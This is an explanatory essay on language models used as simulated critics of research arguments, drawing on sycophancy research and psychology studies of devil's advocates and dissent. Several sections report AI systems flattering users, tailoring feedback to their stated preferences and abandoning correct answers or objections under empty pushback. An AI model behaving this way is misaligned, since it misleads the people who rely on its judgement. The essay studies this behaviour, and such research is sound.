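# Simulated critics and interlocutors as tools for stress-testing research arguments

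## What a simulated critic is and how its usefulness can be measured

A simulated critic is a language model instructed to object to an argument, usually in the role of a reviewer, an expert or an opponent. Researchers use such critics to find the weak points of a paper or a plan before referees and rivals do. The practice draws on peer review, the devil's advocate, who argues against a position regardless of personal belief, and the red team, a group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. Simulated critics take much less time and effort to consult than human ones. A model can produce twenty objections in a minute, even to a draft too rough for colleagues to agree to read. Researchers have to test whether those objections improve the draft, and the result depends a good deal on what they count as improvement.

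Suppose a researcher drafts an argument that an after-school tutoring programme raises exam marks. Two hundred pupils in one town signed up, two hundred did not, and those who signed up gained eight points more over the year. The hidden flaw is that pupils chose whether to join, and the keen ones might have improved anyway. The researcher pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks for the harshest review a hostile referee could write.

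One objection that comes back reads, "Motivated pupils were more likely to enrol and more likely to improve without help, so the gap cannot be credited to the tutoring." Another reads, "The sample is limited, and the findings may not generalise to other settings." If the first is right, the paper's conclusion is unsupported. The second looks equally severe as written, but it is true of nearly any empirical paper, and the researcher can answer it with a sentence in the limitations section without changing anything else.

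### Models, personas and roles

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A persona is the character or role set for the model by an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are a sceptical statistician refereeing for a leading journal."

Simulated critics commonly play one of four roles. A reviewer judges the whole work by the standards of its field, while an expert checks the part within their speciality, such as the choice of comparison group in the tutoring study. An opponent argues for the contrary conclusion, and a stakeholder (such as a parent or the official who would pay for the tutors) points out costs and interests that the author may have overlooked. None of them supplies authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing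 view.

The role assigned to a simulated critic can change its verdict on the same paper. *ReviewerToo* (2025), an experiment with AI reviewers on submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that some personas, including the permissive and critical ones, diverged strongly from the others. A harsh review may therefore reflect little more than the instruction to be harsh.

### Why models tend to agree

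A hostile persona also has to work against sycophancy, a tendency models pick up in training to agree with, flatter or give way to the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in 2022 and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with an added line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive or negative to match, though the text had not changed. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted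 a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are now obsolete, but either behaviour would make a critic unreliable, because it would adjust its objections to suit the author's feelings or withdraw them when the author pushed back.

The usual explanation is that training rewards human approval. In a common form of training, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also favoured truthful answers.

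Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference turns into behaviour. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the untrained model's answers that endorse it. Under light training pressure β, the share changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers).

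Agreement therefore grows whenever raters' tastes give agreeing answers a higher average score. If the model almost never endorses the falsehood initially, the middle term, p(1 − p), is close to zero, so light training barely increases agreement.

Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Most of the measured sycophancy came from the earlier stages, in which a model learns from raw text and then from example answers.

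Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from dropping a stated answer because the user objects. The first appeared in every base model, meaning a model trained only on raw text. The second was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with further training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw base models abandon correct answers more often than their further-trained successors. However, that study's simulated users escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues sent only a bare objection. The discrepancy makes little practical difference to someone who wants a critic, because every chatbot on offer has had further training.

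Newer models do better on the early sycophancy probes. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 22 of 24 sycophancy rates on probes of this kind were zero, and interprets this as a sign that the probes had become too easy. Subtler probes still detect sycophancy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, to 106 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Ending the question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. Announcing a settled choice before asking about it raised agreement by 24 points over a neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Personal decisions differ from research arguments, but an author who writes "I'm fairly settled on this design, is it sound?" has probably made a favourable answer more likely.

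### Recall, precision and the likelihood ratio

Recall is the share of the real flaws in a work that a critic finds. Precision is the share of its objections that are valid. Suppose a longer draft of the tutoring paper has 4 real flaws, and a critic returns 20 objections, of which 3 are valid and each identifies a different flaw. Recall is 3/4, or 75%. Precision is 3/20, or 15%, so the author must read and dismiss 17 invalid objections to find the 3 valid ones. Asking for 40 objections might catch the last flaw, but it would also give the author a longer list to check.

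Recall is the easier of the two to measure, because an experimenter can plant errors and count how many the critic reports. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line set of instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the spread is a reason not to treat "AI review" as having a single level of skill.

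Precision is harder to measure because someone has to decide whether each complaint is justified. As *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out, a critic that flags an unaltered passage may have invented a problem or found a real one. Answer keys also omit some valid objections. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reviewed 100 objections that had matched nothing in its key and judged 67 of them valid or plausible. The paper was evaluating its own system, so the figure may be too high, but it suggests that measured precision is often too low.

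Measurements can also overstate a critic's usefulness. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers with individual human reviewers on a pooled list of critical flaws. The AI system with the best recall found 64% of the flaws, compared with 31% for the humans, and only about 3.6% of the flaws it named were judged invalid. But the checking procedure tended to accept flaws, especially generic ones, so the true rate of invalid objections could be higher. An objection such as "the findings may not generalise" passes almost any test of validity, so a critic could have near-perfect precision and still give the author nothing to work with.

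The likelihood ratio deals with this problem. It compares how often an objection appears when the argument is flawed with how often it appears when the argument is sound:

likelihood ratio = P(objection | flawed argument) / P(objection | sound argument).

To update on an objection, an author multiplies the prior odds of a flaw by the ratio of the critic's objection rate on flawed arguments to its rate on sound ones. If a critic objects to 90% of flawed arguments and 85% of sound ones, the ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and an objection raises a 50% probability of a flaw to only 51.4%. A critic that objects to 60% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones misses more flaws, but its ratio is 6, so its objection raises the same 50% to 86%.

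If that better critic raises no objection, there is still a 31% chance of a flaw. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist who used a model to attack his or her own proofs makes the same point from experience. Sorting out false alarms took human effort, and the critic's failure to break a claim did not prove it.

A critic told to be hostile will object to sound and flawed arguments alike, so the fact that it objected has a ratio of 1. The ratio is useful for particular objections. For example, in a sound version of the tutoring study, 400 pupils would apply and a lottery would decide which 200 got places. The complaint about motivated pupils should disappear from reviews of this version, while the complaint about generalising should appear just as often as before.

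Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built such twins in the opposite direction. They took 133 accepted papers and broke the reasoning in some copies, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim, and made only harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout in others. They then compared how much the automatic reviews discussed soundness, how positive they were and what scores they gave. The broken logic did not have a significantly larger effect than the harmless edits for any of the systems. A control reviewer that the researchers had rigged to mention the planted flaw did show a clear difference, so the method could detect one.

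The systems in that experiment ran on models no later than GPT-4.1, and the detection rates that Zubeldia and colleagues report show that newer models detect much more. But their figures don't give a likelihood ratio, because that requires the share of sound papers against which a critic raises the objection. Their false-positive rate is instead the share of a critic's flags on untouched papers that judges found clearly false, which was below 10% for most systems.

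### Recognising pseudo-dissent

Pseudo-dissent means objections that look critical but that the critic would raise whether or not the argument is sound, or would drop if the author pushed back without a new reason. An author can test an objection for both faults, and can also check whether it is valid and targets a step the conclusion needs.

We can state fairly exactly what a conclusion depends on. Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper as a hierarchy in which results support conclusions and conclusions support the main finding, with nothing superfluous at any level, so removing any element leaves whatever is above it unsupported. In the tutoring study, the finding depends on the two groups having been alike apart from the tutoring, but not on the town being typical of the country, unless the author claims that it is.

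To test whether the critic would raise the same objection to a sound argument, the author can repair the suspected flaw, submit the repaired version in a fresh conversation with the same prompt, and check whether the objection reappears. Each version needs more than one run because an objection can appear or disappear by chance; Dycke and Gurevych found that even harmless edits changed much of what the reviews asserted. The prompt also should not presuppose the verdict. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to problems in statics, the mechanics of structures at rest, along with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, confirmed the correct work only 56.5% of the time. A request to "find the fatal flaw" also presumes an error, and may well lead a model to report one in a sound argument.

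*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules that suit a critic facing pushback. A model should keep a supported position against insistence, distress or appeals to status, and should revise it when new facts or reasoning warrant a change. The critic should therefore keep its objection about motivation if the tutoring paper's author replies "I disagree, the comparison is fine", but withdraw it if the author replies that a lottery decided who got a place. One experiment in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used a script that any author could copy, in which the user answers the model's case with "I do not agree with your argument" and repeats the line for three more turns. An AI referee in *When AI reviews science* (2026) broke the first rule, raising its score for 81% of papers after a confident rebuttal that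 offered no new evidence.

A critic is right to withdraw an invalid objection. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can reason before they answer, pushback leads them to correct their own mistakes more than it leads them to cave in. A fair test therefore lets the critic reply in full and counts the valid objections it drops separately from the invalid ones. A withdrawal also does not prove the author right. If the critic gives up the point about motivated pupils after being told four times that it is wrong, the objection still holds, because the pupils chose for themselves.

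### What studies count as success

Experiments on simulated critics measure six things: how satisfied people were, how many objections the critic raised, how many revisions the author made, how much the author's confidence changed, whether the author's judgements became more correct, and whether the work got better. The author wants only the last two. The other four are easier to measure, but each can improve without the argument getting any better.

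Users' satisfaction with a critic depends on its manner as well as the substance of what it says. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate conversations with chatbots and identified uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement as three components of perceived sycophancy. Obsequious chatbots made a poor impression, but excited ones made a good one, so an author may like a critic for its enthusiasm.

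Counting objections is a weak measure of a critic's usefulness, because the critic can be asked for more of them and even a correct objection may not affect its own verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports that AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers that experimenters had planted in papers, yet five such errors lowered the overall score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Counting revisions has a similar weakness. In an ICLR trial that *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises, 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after a model commented on them, which shows that they acted on the comments but not that they judged the papers more accurately. A count of revisions would also include minor ones, such as the tutoring researcher's added sentence about other towns.

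Confidence can rise or fall for bad reasons. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that people grew surer of their guesses after talking to a chatbot that did not bring them closer to the right answer. In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, some with a chatbot and some without. Confidence and accuracy rose together. On the tasks with a right answer, people who had used the chatbot were somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, than people who had decided alone. The transcripts could mislead a reader about this benefit, because the chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, which looks like bad advice.

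That result is informative because it comes from a comparison with people who had no chatbot. A test of whether a simulated critic improves drafts needs a similar comparison, because drafts improve anyway when their authors spend more time on them. The study must compare authors who use the critic with authors who spend the same amount of time revising without it, and the graders must not know which drafts were revised with the critic.

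## Assigned devil's advocates and sincere dissenters among people

From 1587 until 1983, the Catholic Church appointed an official, the original devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by suggesting that the reported miracles were fraudulent. Management writers later recommended the same device to committees that agree too quickly. The advice assumes that an objection works whether or not the person raising it believes it. Psychologists have tested that assumption on people, and their results give some reason to expect that a model playing a sceptic will do less good than a colleague who really disagrees.

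### The same words from an advocate and a dissenter

In 1998 the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began an experiment that held the arguments constant and varied only what listeners believed about the person making them. Nemeth describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each participant chose one of eight award bands for pain and suffering, from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers knew from pretesting that people favour low awards in this case, and every participant started below $150,000.

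The messages on the screens came from a program, not the other people at the table. Each participant read that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition the remaining person, B, agreed too. In the other conditions B argued for a high award, and participants learned either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

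Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Coders counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted whether they favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts, and these were balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their own low figure. Nemeth writes that they seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right all along.

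Nemeth blames the role-playing. Listeners who know that a speaker is acting can't tell how her words relate to her beliefs. They see no courage or conviction in what she says, and they can't hope to change her mind, because she will keep playing the role whatever they say. They can answer her objection, but it gives them little reason to think they might be wrong.

Assigned dissent could plausibly strengthen the original view in this way, but that explanation goes slightly beyond the evidence. Nemeth reports that people defended themselves more against the advocate than against the sincere dissenter. Showing that an advocate leaves people more entrenched than no dissent would require the same difference between groups with an advocate and groups with no dissent, and the article doesn't report one.

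Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, asked whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if listeners knew she believed her case. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed dissenting comments from a script. In the authentic dissent condition, she simply disagreed. In three others, the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either knew nothing about her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed her case. Afterwards, each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible. Only the authentic dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure.

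The listeners' response seems partly sensible. An assigned advocate, like a model told to be hostile, would have objected to any proposal, so her objection is no evidence of a flaw. A sincere dissenter's objection is evidence that at least one person considered the matter and was unconvinced. But by that reasoning, the advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere should have been as useful as the dissenter. She wasn't, so something about the assignment itself seems to have spoiled the effect.

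Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent made anyone more correct. The injury case had no right answer, and a longer list of solutions need not contain a better one. Nemeth's article also gives the direction of the differences but not their size. However, participants read typed objections on a screen, so the setting was much closer to using a chatbot than a boardroom argument would be.

### What groups choose to read

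Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, measured whether people look for evidence against their own views, which matters more directly to a researcher. They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually chosen the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate, so the researchers could compare real disagreement with assigned disagreement.

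*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes the task. A group made a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in, and could then ask for further material, such as experts' evaluations. A one-sentence summary of each item showed which side it supported. Groups whose members agree tend to ask mostly for items that support their decision, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. In the 2002 experiment, real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. The groups' confidence in their decision partly explained the result, presumably because people who have just argued with a colleague are less sure of themselves and so more curious about the other side.

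The devil's advocate was weaker but may still have been useful. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) lists this experiment among those in which structured opposition improved group decision-making.

Expecting an attack can also change what people read. Kerschreiter and colleagues told some groups that already agreed to prepare an essay justifying their decision, and others to prepare for a written debate where they would have to refute counterarguments. Among 41 groups of students, those expecting to write an essay asked for about 1.5 more supporting articles than conflicting ones, while those expecting a debate asked for roughly equal numbers. But 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants, deciding whether Germany should have a professional army, preferred supporting articles whichever task they expected. In a further experiment, confidence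 explained the difference: moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the coming debate, and highly confident groups did not. If the same holds for individuals, expecting a hostile review would do least for writers who are surest of their drafts.

### Assigned opposition compared with none

Management researchers have mostly studied three ways of running a discussion. In devil's advocacy, a member or subgroup attacks a proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the opposition must also propose a rival plan, usually by denying the original's assumptions. Under consensus, the group talks until it agrees. A devil's advocate responding to the tutoring paper would say that the comparison between the two groups of pupils is unsound. Someone using dialectical inquiry would argue that motivation produced the whole eight-point gain, and might propose spending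 the money on something other than tutors.

Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled earlier experiments to settle a dispute about which of the two methods works better. He published a second meta-analysis a year later. Researchers who favour authentic dissent accept that this literature shows benefits. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite the second meta-analysis for the view that these techniques improve group decisions.

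This conflicts with Nemeth's results less than it appears to, because the two literatures make different comparisons. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the earlier research as showing that both methods beat expert-based approaches in which nobody challenges the expert's advice. Nemeth compared the advocate with a sincere dissenter, and an assigned critic could easily be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

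The choice between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry seems to matter less. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. Practice may help with either method. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed middle managers who repeatedly used both methods and a consensus approach. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the two adversarial methods work better with experience.

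The gain over ordinary discussion can be very small. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes a sales-forecasting experiment by Sniezek with four groups of five students. In one technique, the group thought of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than its average estimate, then revised the estimate. This reduced the forecasting error by 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for plain consensus. Groups that picked their best member and submitted that person's estimate reduced it by 7.5%. With so few people, the half-point difference is weak evidence that structured opposition works better than consensus.

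Critics of the positive findings point out that these methods do several things at once. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that assigning roles also gives the discussion a structure, which could account for the better decisions. Greitemeyer and colleagues object that in the typical experiment every member received the same information, so the procedure may only have made each person think harder about facts they already had.

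That second doubt comes close to supporting the use of a simulated critic by a researcher working alone. Greitemeyer and colleagues mention studies from the 1980s in which decision-makers working alone read a devil's advocate's written critique and made better use of their information as a result. These are the human experiments most similar to an author reading a page of objections from a model.

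### When the missing fact is in someone else's head

Thinking harder about familiar facts doesn't help when only a colleague knows the decisive fact. Psychologists study this situation with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which each group member's information points to the wrong answer and only the pooled information reveals the right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used one to test whether sincere dissent helps groups find the right answer.

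Three students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose among four pilots. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers gave each student only part of this information, with three good and three bad points for the best pilot and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore began by favouring a weaker candidate.

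| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Dissent helped even when every dissenter was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, while groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. In one unanimous group, members stated their preferences, found that they matched, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts.

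The benefit of wrong dissenters is the less certain part of the result. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers had to form groups based on preferences people already held, so the assignment was not fully random. Stasser and Titus, who introduced the hidden profile in 1985, had found no benefit from disagreement, although at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mixture of opinions. The airline experiment also had no assigned devil's advocates, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped as much as sincere dissenters.

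Greitemeyer and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by assigning positions. Groups of three chose among three options, such as flats to rent. Each member argued for one option for three minutes, regardless of personal preference, and members then swapped options twice so that everyone argued for all three. The group then had four minutes to discuss the options openly and decide. Other groups discussed the options freely for up to 13 minutes. Each of the 28 groups worked through four problems, the first three of which were hidden profiles.

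The assigned roles improved the discussion. Groups that used them mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% in free discussion. By the third and fourth problems, they also mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, by 0.77 and 1.15 standard deviations. But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were correct, and groups nearly always chose what most of their members had wanted beforehand. With 28 groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

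An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers suggests why more facts did not lead to better choices. People with a mistaken first preference read the record of a fictitious discussion that contained every relevant fact, and most of them kept their preference. They judged the facts that supported it to be more credible and important than the others. A simulated critic could fail in the same way if it raises the right objection but the author decides that it is minor.

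Other hidden-profile research is more favourable to assigned advocates. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave teams a murder mystery in which each member held a critical clue. As Roberto (2012) describes it, they asked one member of some teams to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently, and those teams performed much better than teams without an advocate. These advocates had to question their teammates, whereas the students choosing flats had to argue for an option they might not like. That may explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two kinds of advocate directly.

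An assigned advocate may also work best where real doubt already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep backing a losing course. Perhaps the role gives a doubter permission to speak, which would not help an author working alone.

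### Red teams and considering the opposite

Organisations often expand the devil's advocate into a red team, but there is little controlled evidence for doing so. Collins finds some support from mock trials and war games but little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions. Collins also notes that researchers have studied devil's advocates much less in organisations than in laboratories. One likely reason is that a firm that rewrites its plan after its red team attacks it never learns how the original would have turned out. Red teams may still be worth having, but their popularity is not evidence that simulated critics work.

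At the other extreme, a person can challenge their own beliefs without an opponent. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that many biases come from failing to think of possibilities that contradict one's current belief. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, covered how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. This reduced bias more than urging participants to be fair and unbiased did.

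The instruction probably works because it names a specific mental step, while "be unbiased" describes only the desired result. The tutoring paper's author could ask whether the comparison would still have seemed convincing if the tutored pupils had scored eight points below the others. The author would surely have noticed then that the pupils had chosen whether to join.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit for anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull a person's estimate toward it. Listing arguments against the suggested number weakened this effect, even among experts in a real-world setting. Neither set of experiments asked people to find the flaw in a long argument of their own, so applying these results to research papers is a guess. Still, asking people to consider opposing arguments is free and takes a minute, so a simulated critic should outperform that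 instruction before anyone credits the model with the improvement.

### What a language model could supply

Sincerity is the hardest part of dissent to simulate. An author who types "act as a hostile referee" knows that the objections are assigned. Even if the model had something like a settled opinion of the draft, that would not be enough, because Nemeth's sincere advocate did no better than the other advocates once the experimenter had given her the role. A prompt that doesn't presuppose the verdict may produce something closer to authentic dissent. Whether people would take such an answer as seriously as a colleague's disagreement is an open question, since everyone in Nemeth's experiments believed that the dissenter was human.

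Persistence is easier to build into a simulated critic, at least in principle. Nemeth's accomplice kept to her script for eight rounds, and a developer could write software that makes a model restate an objection until the author answers it. Without such software, models often drop objections in response to empty rebuttals. This is the opposite of the problem Nemeth saw in assigned dissent, which she argued fails partly because listeners can't persuade someone playing a role to change position.

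A dissenter's courage impresses listeners because dissent is risky. Even a person assigned to play devil's advocate risks ostracism for challenging powerful members of a group, according to Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, who gave the role to an AI system instead. A model has no career to damage, so it can raise an objection that a junior colleague would keep quiet about, but the author learns nothing from its willingness to speak.

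A model has the most to offer as a source of information. It can draw on published work from fields the author has never read, and the airline experiment suggests that a critic can be useful without knowing more than everyone else, since the students who favoured the best pilot had no more facts than their partners. A major limitation is that a model lacks the unpublished local knowledge that makes up a hidden profile. A teacher at one of the schools might know that staff had steered the most ambitious pupils towards the tutoring, and no persona will supply that fact. But a model can generate a question about how the pupils came to enrol, much as Roberto's advocates questioned their teammates, and the author can then ask the teacher.

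## A language-model devil's advocate in group decisions

Since 2024, several research teams have tested language models as devil's advocates in group decisions. In most of these experiments, the model either improved the group's decision or made the meeting more pleasant, but not both.

### Challenging a recommendation or challenging the group

People increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI, and groups tend to follow bad AI advice even more readily than individuals do. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) made what they describe as a first attempt to counter this with a simulated critic. Strangers met online in groups of three and predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each case, they read a short profile of the defendant, with details such as age,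 race and criminal record, and made private predictions. They then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and decided by majority vote. Correct decisions earned a bonus.

To give RiskComp a blind spot, the researchers trained it on real records but left out Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult offences. In the experiment's cases, it was correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others, so a group that always followed it would have been correct about 56% of the time. The practice cases included no defendants from the group it handled badly, and participants had no chance to discover the problem.

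The critic ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. It argued against RiskComp's prediction in some groups and the majority's initial prediction in others. In half of the designs, the critic was static and posted three objections of under 20 words each, only at the start. In the interactive designs, the model checked each new message and replied with a challenge only if the message both analysed the case and supported the prediction the critic was arguing against. In total, 350 people in 120 groups completed the experiment, including the groups that had no critic.

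Only the interactive critic of RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). For a right-or-wrong outcome, that is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case in eight. The evidence for this gain is weak because the study compared each of four designs with groups that had no critic. Even if none of the designs worked, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold could be as high as 19%. When Chiang and colleagues compared the four designs with one another, critics of RiskComp did slightly better than critics of the majority (p = 0.064), and interactivity made no significant difference to accuracy.

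The improvement came mainly from cases like those RiskComp was trained on. The main reason for trying a critic was to make groups less likely to follow RiskComp when it was wrong, but none of the critics did this to a significant degree. The language model had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how RiskComp was trained. In one group, a static critic asked, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question, but nobody in the discussion had the information to answer it.

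Because the critic argued against RiskComp's prediction whether it was right or wrong, any benefit must have come from how people responded. Discussions with the interactive critic of RiskComp ran about 200 words longer than those with no critic, and the transcripts show the interactive critics asking people to consider the whole profile and support their assumptions with evidence. Groups that read the static critic's objections to RiskComp seemed to follow RiskComp more often when it was right (p = 0.062). If that result is real, a weak objection can reassure people about a sound recommendation.

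Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not persuasive enough, much as Nemeth found with human advocates, and that contradicting people may have discouraged them from talking. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic attacked the majority than when it attacked RiskComp. People may also give up a program's prediction more easily than their own. Only 17 groups had the interactive critic of the majority, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

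The interactive critic of RiskComp was the only critic that improved decisions, and the groups that argued with it were the most accurate. Yet they gave their own performance the lowest average rating of any design. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups with no critic. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as it helped them. Some participants lost patience with critics that repeated themselves or asked about facts missing from the profiles, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A team that chose its critic by how the meeting felt might well have rejected the one that improved its decisions.

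### A junior member with an AI ally

A group can also go wrong because the person who sees the problem is afraid to mention it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with 12 groups of four Korean participants. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and had to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually disagreed with the seniors. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, although the researchers eventually paid everyone the same.

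Each group made two decisions, one on its own and one with a critic running on GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the critic acknowledged the majority's view and then gently challenged it, usually with a question. With the critic, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and seniors were also more satisfied. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it, did not improve significantly. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. A senior said the critic was a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on.

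These findings all concern the group's atmosphere. Neither choice had a right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the critic led to better decisions.

In a larger experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups, Lee and colleagues tried to give the junior more protection. In half the groups, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. The AI also kept posting counterarguments it had generated itself, so that the seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior. Only the junior knew about the private channel. The other 12 groups received only the AI-generated counterarguments, and every group also made one decision without any AI.

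| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and rephrased messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel did the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. Juniors who had it felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than they did without any AI. They typed more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings hardly changed, so the people with power would not have noticed that anything was wrong.

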